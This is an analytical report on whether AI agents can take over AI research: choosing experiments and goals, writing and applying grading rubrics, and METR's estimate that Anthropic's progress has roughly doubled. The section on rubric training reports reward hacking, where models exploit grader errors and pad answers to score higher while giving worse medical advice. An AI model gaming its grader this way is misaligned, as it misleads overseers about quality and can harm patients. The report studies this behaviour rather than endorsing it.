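Kanke's own experiment tested newer models than Baig and colleagues did, and it collected results from the experiments the models proposed. Six models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three models judged how valuable the results were.

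The agents' top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, and in nearly half of the cases this was also its top-ranked experiment. The agents tended to write down obvious ideas first and then rank them highly, so the rankings added little information beyond the order in which the ideas were written.

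Their forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke used the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed. However, a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the plans did about as well. The agent's extra reading of the literature and code had not measurably improved its forecasts.

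Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score would stay the same and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. Models can therefore predict some results, but not well enough to skip many experiments. Neither Kanke nor Jaffe and Sherburn had human forecasts for comparison, so people might be no better.

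### Choosing the goal

There is more evidence about who chooses research goals than about how well agents would choose them. OpenAI sorted its research agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies from earlier in the year, which found no sign that people at any of them had let agents choose research priorities or budgets. Agents might still be good at choosing goals, since these findings only describe what companies delegate to them.

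Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose research directions effectively. Machines that could do this would have taken over what he considered the only meaningful human role in Wen and colleagues' project.

Parv Mahajan and colleagues published *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill, in December 2025. It distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments). The team gave models summaries of 38 reinforcement learning papers from early 2024, with the results removed, and asked which of two projects was more worth pursuing. It then compared the resulting ranking with how quickly each paper had gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly.

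Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that citations are a poor measure of how good a research goal is. Papers from famous laboratories attract citations more easily, and papers about failed projects are seldom published. Nobody tested whether human researchers could predict citations better, and all three models are now old.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) instead compares models' choices with those of paper authors. Eight models read the aim and results of a recent AI paper and chose between two possible next directions, one suggested by the paper's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. Each model saw the 80 pairs in both orders, and its choice counted as a match only if it picked the authors' direction both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. The models matched the authors in 45% to 67.5%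 of pairs and consistently preferred the other direction in 15% to 36%.

Ten people who tried 23 of the pairs chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%. The best model must have chosen the authors' direction in at least 67.5% of its individual answers, so it probably agreed with the authors about as often as these people did.

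Picking the authors' suggestion doesn't show that a model is good at choosing goals, because in 80% of the pairs that suggestion was also the one worded more like the rest of the paper. A script that always chose the more similar text would have beaten every model without understanding any of the research. The authors' suggestion also may not have been the better one, since researchers sometimes list future work they have no intention of doing.

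Kanke's agents had more freedom because they could choose their own question, using a paper as inspiration. Of their experiments, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the less obvious ideas, so some models stay closer to the paper than others. Doctoral students given the same papers might also stay close to them, but nobody has tested this.

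### Why agents do better with experiments than with proposals

An agent that chooses experiments can read the result of a poor first idea and try something else after losing an hour or two of computing, whereas an agent that judges proposals gives one answer and isn't told whether it was right. In TasteVal, agents can make up for weak intuition by correcting mistakes quickly, which may be why they performed worse when the score was hidden.

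Opus 5 was roughly level with the experts on four TasteVal tasks but close to guessing on TASTE, so being good at experiments with a quick score doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests also cover different subjects, and people may find safety proposals harder to judge than ways to train a model. Still, it counts against the idea that practice on scored tasks will automatically produce every kind of research judgement.

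Training is also harder when experts disagree. A developer can score a million experiments by computer, but would need researchers to compare proposals. In TASTE, the researchers' first answers matched barely more than half the time. Baig and colleagues examined what caused the disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and experiments could resolve these. A further 21% came from different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

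More data won't resolve disagreements between researchers who want different things. If one prefers a small, reliable improvement and another prefers a small chance of a large one, a model can't match both preferences. Choosing a goal is therefore partly a decision about priorities, which a company has to make whether people or agents do the research.

### Testing whether choosing goals is a separate skill

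Kanke proposes giving agents and human researchers the same budget to divide among their own experiments, and letting them revise their plans after the first results. This would be fairly cheap and would provide the missing human comparison. But it would mostly test how well each group chooses experiments, since the projects would be small and the results would arrive quickly.

An AI company could compare how well agents and experienced researchers choose research problems by keeping everything else the same. It would first write down its priorities, so that neither group was judged worse for having different ones. The researchers and the agents would each propose 30 problems and choose their best ten. The company would add ten problems picked at random from the remaining proposals, then give all 30 projects to the same kind of agent with the same computing budget. After a year, outside researchers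 would judge the results without knowing who had chosen each problem, and the company would record which results its other teams had used.

The random group matters because Wen and colleagues argue that variety may be enough. If the researchers' choices were no better than the random ones, human taste in goals would be worth less than most researchers think, and agents would have little to catch up on.

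One round would compare people only with that year's agents, but repeating it with later models would show whether choosing goals is a separate skill from choosing experiments. If the agents' goals improved along with their TasteVal scores, both would probably reflect the same general ability, and better models would eventually choose good goals without special training. If agents became ten times as efficient at choosing experiments but their goals were still no better than the random ones, they would have to learn to choose goals in some other way.

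## Can agents judge quality in a specialist field?

A company can wait a year for outside researchers to judge a set of projects, but it needs scores much faster when it trains a model. A medical training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) produced about 150,000 answers, each of which needed a score. Specialists in medicine, law or design therefore have to define a good answer in advance, in a form that software can apply.

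Language models can now apply a specialist's written criteria about as consistently as specialists do. They can also write criteria that are about as useful as doctors' for training a model, at least when they have a good answer to work from. They are less reliable on rare, dangerous errors, and there is almost no evidence on how well they perform when a field changes.

### How specialists supply a score

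Some specialists label examples. The medical expert at Oracle Health, for instance, recoded 117 visits. Others build training environments. An environment for medical coding might contain a patient's record, a tool for looking up codes and a rule for scoring the finished claim. Specialists also write rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) and check whether a model applies them properly.

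Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example of a rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending a safe dose, 4 for explaining why doctors correct the problem only partly at first, and up to 8 for lesser details. The usual score is

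points for the criteria met ÷ points available

so an answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 17 ÷ 22, or 77%.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics on a much larger scale, with 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by doctors. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 doctors contributed over 11 months. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether each answer meets each criterion.

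OpenAI also had physicians make some of the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two to five physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Agreement between two physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on the kind of criterion, and agreement between the model and a physician had the same range.

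*MeditronFO* (2026), a newer test, found a similar result. It used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 0.698 against the physicians' decisions, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other's.

Agents can therefore take over applying the criteria, although doctors had already done the harder work of choosing them. Changing the grader can also change the scores, so a company that switches graders can't compare its new scores with its old ones. Gemma-4-31B scored one model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's grader did on the full benchmark, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on.

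Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict the doctors were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation left out relevant information, but did not rise when the medicine was uncertain. Adding the missing facts would therefore help a little, but most of the disagreement would remain unexplained.

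### Rubrics written by models and by experts

In the most useful comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rubrics. They used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the grader used during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Only its own rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
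| Model-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model had reference answers. Without those answers, they still provided about three-quarters of the improvement that the physicians' rubrics gave over a plain rating. In another run with slightly more training data, GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2% without reference answers, so a better model may depend less on them.

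These results are evidence that agents can define quality in a specialist field, but specialists were still part of the process. The reference answers stood in for expert guidance, and physicians had written the criteria for the final test. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that grader rewards.

Training the model to imitate expert answers produced a score of only 20.4%. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the human-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics either. Doctors can evidently describe a better answer than they usually write, so there is good reason to ask specialists for criteria as well as examples.

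Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write rubrics and improve them by checking which criteria separated a strong model's answers from a weak one's. They then ranked answers from eight other models, some of them newer than GPT-5.1, once with these rubrics and once with rubrics written by experts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428 across four benchmarks, and 0.388 on HealthBench.

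Training on the generated rubrics still raised another small model's score on physicians' criteria by 20.5%. A rubric can apparently improve a small model without ranking answers as experts would. The experiment included no model trained on physicians' rubrics, so it doesn't show how much the differences between the two kinds of rubric lowered the score. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, which takes much less time than writing them from scratch.

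Model-written rubrics are weakest on safety. In *RubricBench* (2026), models used rubrics to choose the better of two answers. With human-written rubrics, they were right about 85% of the time overall and more than 90% on safety questions, but with their own rubrics they were right on only 25–30% of the safety questions. A later method, in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), came within 0.3 points of human rubrics overall, but human rubrics were still better at high-stakes distinctions such as when to refuse a request. Such cases are rare, so an average score hides this weakness.

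*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finance in which experts write general guidance once and agents write a rubric for each question. One agent researches the expected answers, and another, running a different company's model, checks the sources and calculations. Three analysts compared the agents' rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which were which, and each preferred the agents' rubrics overall.

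The test didn't use the rubrics for training, and the analysts worked in-house. They also found gaps in the agents' rubrics, such as missing steps and overly wide margins for error. But Lee and colleagues confirmed errors in some expert rubrics too, so an agent's rubric isn't always wrong where it differs from the expert's. In this system, experts contribute their judgement mostly through the guidance, which agents can reuse for many questions.

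### What a list of criteria can miss

Specialists may also recognise quality that their own rubrics don't capture. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored each answer with an expert-written rubric for some tasks and chose the better of two answers for others.

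The ranking produced from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics. A typical choice also took 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes using the rubrics. Lawyers picked the answer from the higher level only 66.9% of the time, but combining many choices cancelled out much of the noise in individual ones.

One explanation is that lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to list. Another is that they prefer longer answers, and the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker answers so that they were longer than the better ones, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) adds that real answers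 differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect. The experiment therefore suggests that lawyers use tacit judgement, but does not isolate its effect.

A model can learn from such choices, but it would be harder to find out what it had learned, because the choices don't come with reasons. Models also only partly reproduced the lawyers' rankings. When models and lawyers both chose between pairs, the correlation between their rankings was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for its smaller version.

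Training can make the gaps in a rubric much worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained a small model using the total points from medical checklists. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the important decision right.

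After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care. Before any training, the researchers had also edited answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

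A partial remedy is to give points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the formula, the safe dose and the reason for partial correction form one group worth 14 points. An answer without the safe dose would then score 8 ÷ 22, or 36%, instead of 77%. The researchers grouped criteria this way and gave each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' agreed criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

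A grader that agrees well with doctors before training can become unreliable during it, because the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared graders with a panel of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits at first and 65% by the end. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

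With a stronger grader, false credits stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But models judging without a rubric still preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Better graders therefore solve only part of the problem, and someone still has to notice what the rubric leaves out.

### Who has to build the training environments?

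Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argues that further progress needs specialists to build them. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it could be right. The medical coding reward, for example, ignored the order of the diagnoses, and a specialist would be much more likely to catch such a mistake before training began.

By contrast, in an account from the CSET workshop, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Toner and colleagues report that this was far more than he could have created by himself.

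This is good evidence that AI can multiply one person's output, but the account omits what the environments covered, how much checking they needed and how many were useful. In AutoDataBench, most of the tasks that agents wrote were too easy or too hard to be useful. The employee also works in AI research, where he could probably recognise a bad environment, but he might not notice if a thousand hospital environments all rewarded the same billing error.

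Mechanize and the employee could both be right if specialists design a few good environments for agents to vary, rather than building every one themselves. A company could test this by training one model on 50 environments built by specialists and another on 1,000 generated without specialists, using the same computing power for each. The second model might do better because its environments are more varied, or it might learn their shared mistakes more thoroughly.

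### What users' expertise adds

Domain knowledge also seems to help people who use agents directly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the records and rated how well each user understood the task, from novice to expert, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

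Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success meant Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison is between people doing similar kinds of work of similar estimated value. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

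Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the field may be enough for many tasks. Occupation mattered less: among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

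These results fit the view that people supply domain judgement while agents take over the technical work. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same records, and one sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify. A user who asks for more tests could therefore look more expert and also produce more evidence of success. Anthropic could not see whether the work proved useful later. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a person, which would be the best evidence on whether agents can manage without one.

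### Drawing out an expert's unwritten rules

Kramper's *Encoding and automating implicit knowledge* gives a more detailed example of how a company might collect an expert's judgement. It describes building an agent for a construction firm. The agent reads a project's specifications and drafts the list of products to include in a bid. Nobody at the firm had written down how its expert chose the products, and at first the only data was one document with a few scribbles on it.

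Kramper began by asking the expert questions, then drew the workflow for the expert to correct. Kramper next drafted a half-finished document from an earlier project, marking guesses for the expert to accept or change. Early versions of the software handled one small step at a time, so each correction applied to a particular decision. As the corrections accumulated, Kramper let the agent draft the whole list.

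The software now records every difference between the agent's draft and the expert's final version. A second agent studies these differences and proposes changes, such as a fixed rule in the code, advice in the agent's instructions or a new test. Kramper decides which proposals to keep, having found that models approve their own changes too readily and that this makes the system worse over time.

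On the latest project, the agent matched the expert on 51 of 63 decisions, or 81%. Work that used to take the expert 2.5 hours now takes 20 minutes, including 15 minutes of review. The agent can also suggest products that the specifications don't name, because it has learned what the expert usually prefers. Much of this knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, since the expert could express it once there was a draft to correct.

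The case is weak evidence about other firms. It covers one expert and one project, and the person who built the system also counted the matches. Even if the 63 decisions were a random sample, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 89%. The expert also started from the agent's draft and may have accepted some choices he would not have made himself. The count treats all decisions as equally important, but one of the 12 mismatches could have cost the firm more than the other 11 combined.

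### Can past corrections replace the expert?

A company with thousands of an expert's corrections could plausibly do without the expert for decisions that keep recurring, because a correction that becomes a rule can apply to projects the expert never saw. This is much less plausible when the field changes.

Suppose a medical coding agent is right on 95% of decisions, and a new edition of the rules changes the answer to 5% of them. If the agent is equally accurate on both kinds of decision and keeps following the old rules, its accuracy falls to

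0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 90%

A five-point drop could understate the harm, because the agent would get every changed decision wrong and its mistakes would all follow the same pattern. That could expose the hospital to far more legal risk than the same number of random errors.

Agents can deal with some changes by reading. The ICD-10-CM guidelines are public, and *GAPS* (2025) describes a system that generates medical rubrics from authoritative guidelines. Lee and colleagues' agents research the expected answers as of a stated date, so experts don't have to rewrite a rubric every time a company publishes new accounts. The experts' general guidance can stay the same unless the new facts change what counts as good analysis.

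Reusing old criteria is less safe. *Health-SCORE* turns physicians' past criteria into a general list, and one item requires answers to follow "the latest clinical guidelines". The wording stays current, but a grader that lacks the new guidelines will give full marks to an answer that follows the old ones, even if that answer is now dangerous.

Other changes don't appear in any document at first. A builder may learn from a phone call that a supplier has become unreliable, or a hospital may notice that an insurer has started rejecting claims it used to pay. An agent with access to the rejections might spot the pattern too, but only after the hospital had lost money. Until then, each old correction would be evidence for the wrong choice.

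Kramper tests each proposed change on a past project to make sure it doesn't undo earlier improvements. This safeguard could block the right update if the expert's preferences have changed since that project, because the update wouldn't match the old decisions. Somebody would have to know that the test was out of date. Kramper doesn't report such a change in preferences, so the case offers no evidence on how well the system would adapt.

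Gunjal and colleagues' experiment could settle much of this with some changes. Researchers would train identical models on the same medical questions, with the same grader, using rubrics from four sources:

- specialists working without AI
- agents that could read only public guidelines and research
- agents that also had a record of specialists' past corrections
- agents whose rubrics a specialist reviewed for a fixed number of hours.

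Other specialists would compare the models' answers without knowing which rubrics were used to train each model, and would separately count dangerous errors. After a major change in the guidelines, the researchers would repeat the experiment with new questions. The agents could update their rubrics, but agents relying on past corrections would receive no new ones.

If the agents with only public sources matched the specialists before and after the change, they could make this kind of judgement without specialists. If the agents with past corrections matched them at first but fell behind after the change, a company would still need specialists occasionally, and the hours needed to repair the rubrics would indicate how often. If only the reviewed rubrics avoided dangerous errors, a specialist would need to check each new rubric, even if average scores were high.

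## Does automating the parts speed up the whole?

If agents did everything else in a day and a specialist then spent two weeks checking the rubrics, the product would still take more than two weeks. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of such leftover work:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work AI can automate, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that work.

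Suppose a team needs ten weeks to build a medical coding system. Agents can do eight weeks of that work, and a coder's checks take the other two, so *p* is 0.8. If the agents are ten times as fast as people, their part takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the agents took no time, the coder's checks would still take two weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5 times.

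Once agents are fast, making them faster adds little to the overall speed-up. Going from ten times as fast as people to 100 times would raise it only from 3.6 to 4.8. If agents stayed ten times as fast but took over half of the coder's checks, it would rise to 5.3. Even when judgement is a small part of the work, it can therefore determine how long the whole project takes.

The formula assumes that the team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, people change what they do when one part becomes faster. A team that can retrain its model overnight may try twenty versions of the reward instead of two, and end up with a better product rather than finishing sooner.

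### Computing power as a limit

Research on AI models needs processors as well as people, because the only way to test most ideas is to train a model. Suppose a company's processors can run 20 experiments a day. Adding a thousand agents, even at no cost, would give the company more ideas to test but still only 20 results a day.

One reply is that better researchers learn more from the same 20 experiments. Agents could drop weak ideas earlier, end failing runs and write faster code. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same score. But TasteVal used small problems, and some ideas have to be tried on a large model before anyone can trust them.

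Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a formula that falls between these two positions. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is how many times faster the staff work, and *C* is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If only *L* doubles, research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Increasing *L* further always helps, but by less and less.

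Research is only part of AI progress, since models also improve when companies pay for larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to research and one-third to larger runs, which gives

overall progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

The table shows the results when computing stays the same.

| How many times faster staff work | Research speed | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
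| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The exponents are educated guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, staff who worked four times as fast would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. The uncertainty matters a great deal for forecasts, but under all three values, when a company's staff get much faster, its overall progress speeds up by considerably less.

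### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the whole process comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

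The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

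The case for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test those models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several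 plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic had already made a similar estimate. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may plausibly have crossed it.

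### How much of the acceleration came from labour?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because neither the size of the acceleration nor AI's share of it is certain.
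2. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, research speed is the square root of the labour speed-up. Researchers would therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 10 is a rough guess and people are poor judges of their own speed.

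The second step also assumes that computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company would buy more processors if its researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test. METR ruled out training computing power as the cause, but that is separate from the computing power researchers use to try ideas.

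In Greenblatt's formula, making research 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if computing is fixed, but only 2.5 times the labour if computing also increases 2.5-fold. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and computing for 45%. Multiplying labour's 55% by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could add computing power as its labour grew. If extra processors were scarce, or had to be diverted from training runs and paying customers, the company would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. One could also argue that AI caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile. Even so, if Tadepalli is right, free labour would not have produced the same acceleration without the money for more experiments.

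### Tasks without a clear answer

An index built from benchmarks measures performance on tasks that somebody has already specified and can score. METR's figures are therefore good evidence that Anthropic is getting faster at improving its models on such tasks. They do not show whether models are improving equally fast at choosing goals, judging proposals or knowing when a rubric has missed something.

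METR took up part of this question two weeks later, on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. This length at first doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

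Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

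The failed test designs matter for Amdahl's law because designing tests is one of the steps in AI development. If agents train models ten times as fast but people still have to design every useful test, test design takes up a larger share of the total time. METR's staff are demanding judges and may set a higher bar for "useful" than most companies would. But zero useful designs is a striking result for models that can do so much of the other work. Baig and colleagues similarly found that most models choose between research proposals little better than chance.

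Faster progress at an AI company may also do little to improve products elsewhere. Toner and colleagues think this depends on how much data a model needs to learn a new task, and on whether it has to learn by trial and error in the real world. A hospital, for example, has to submit claims to find out whether insurers will accept the billing codes from its new system. A better training algorithm might reduce the number of claims the system has to learn from, but the insurers would still take as long to reply.

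### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several measures of its own productivity, all from the first half of 2026. By May, Claude's share of merged code was above 80%. This doesn't make *p* equal to 0.8 in Amdahl's law, because *p* is a share of people's time. Engineers also spend time on meetings, planning and reading results, and one line of code may take a few seconds to write while another takes a whole afternoon.

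In the second quarter, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used the same figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers might be. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, but one step in his reasoning is useful here. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. For instance, if coding takes half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double that engineer's code output.

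By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise would require that coding once filled at least seven-eighths of the engineers' time. It probably didn't, so either the other work has become faster too, or engineers now produce code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. One example supports the second explanation. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. The fixes were valuable, but they shouldn't be counted as four years of progress on the company's main goals.

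Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A session counted as a success if another Claude model judged that the agent had clearly done what the user asked, without needing correction. The engineers did not know the answers to these problems in advance, so the rise is good evidence that agents need less specification than before. But engineers still chose the problems, and the success rate doesn't measure whether those problems were worth solving, because the judge read only the session. The mix of tasks may also have changed over the six months.

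In the March poll, the research staff's median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI, and this figure has drawn the most criticism. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate excludes extra, low-value work. Anthropic found the overall claim plausible.

### The objection from Redwood Research

Greenblatt's main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4 times" meant. It might mean any of the following:

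- The company would get as much done without AI if all its employees thought, typed and talked four times as fast.
- It would get as much done without AI if it had four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first claim is much stronger than the second, since four people rarely get four times as much done as one. The third can be true even when the overall benefit is small, because people give AI the tasks it is good at and might have skipped some of them without it.

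Greenblatt thought the first claim very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. He suspected that employees who had thought carefully would have given a figure nearer 1.5 than 4. If he came to believe the speed-up was really fourfold, he would shorten his median forecast for fully automated coding from about four years away to 1.3 years.

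Greenblatt also disputed how Anthropic turned the estimate into a forecast. The company had written that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. By his formula, a gain of about 5 times would be enough. If the staff really were four times as fast, Anthropic would have been close to the warning threshold it described as distant.

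METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had found that people have difficulty giving well-calibrated answers to such questions.

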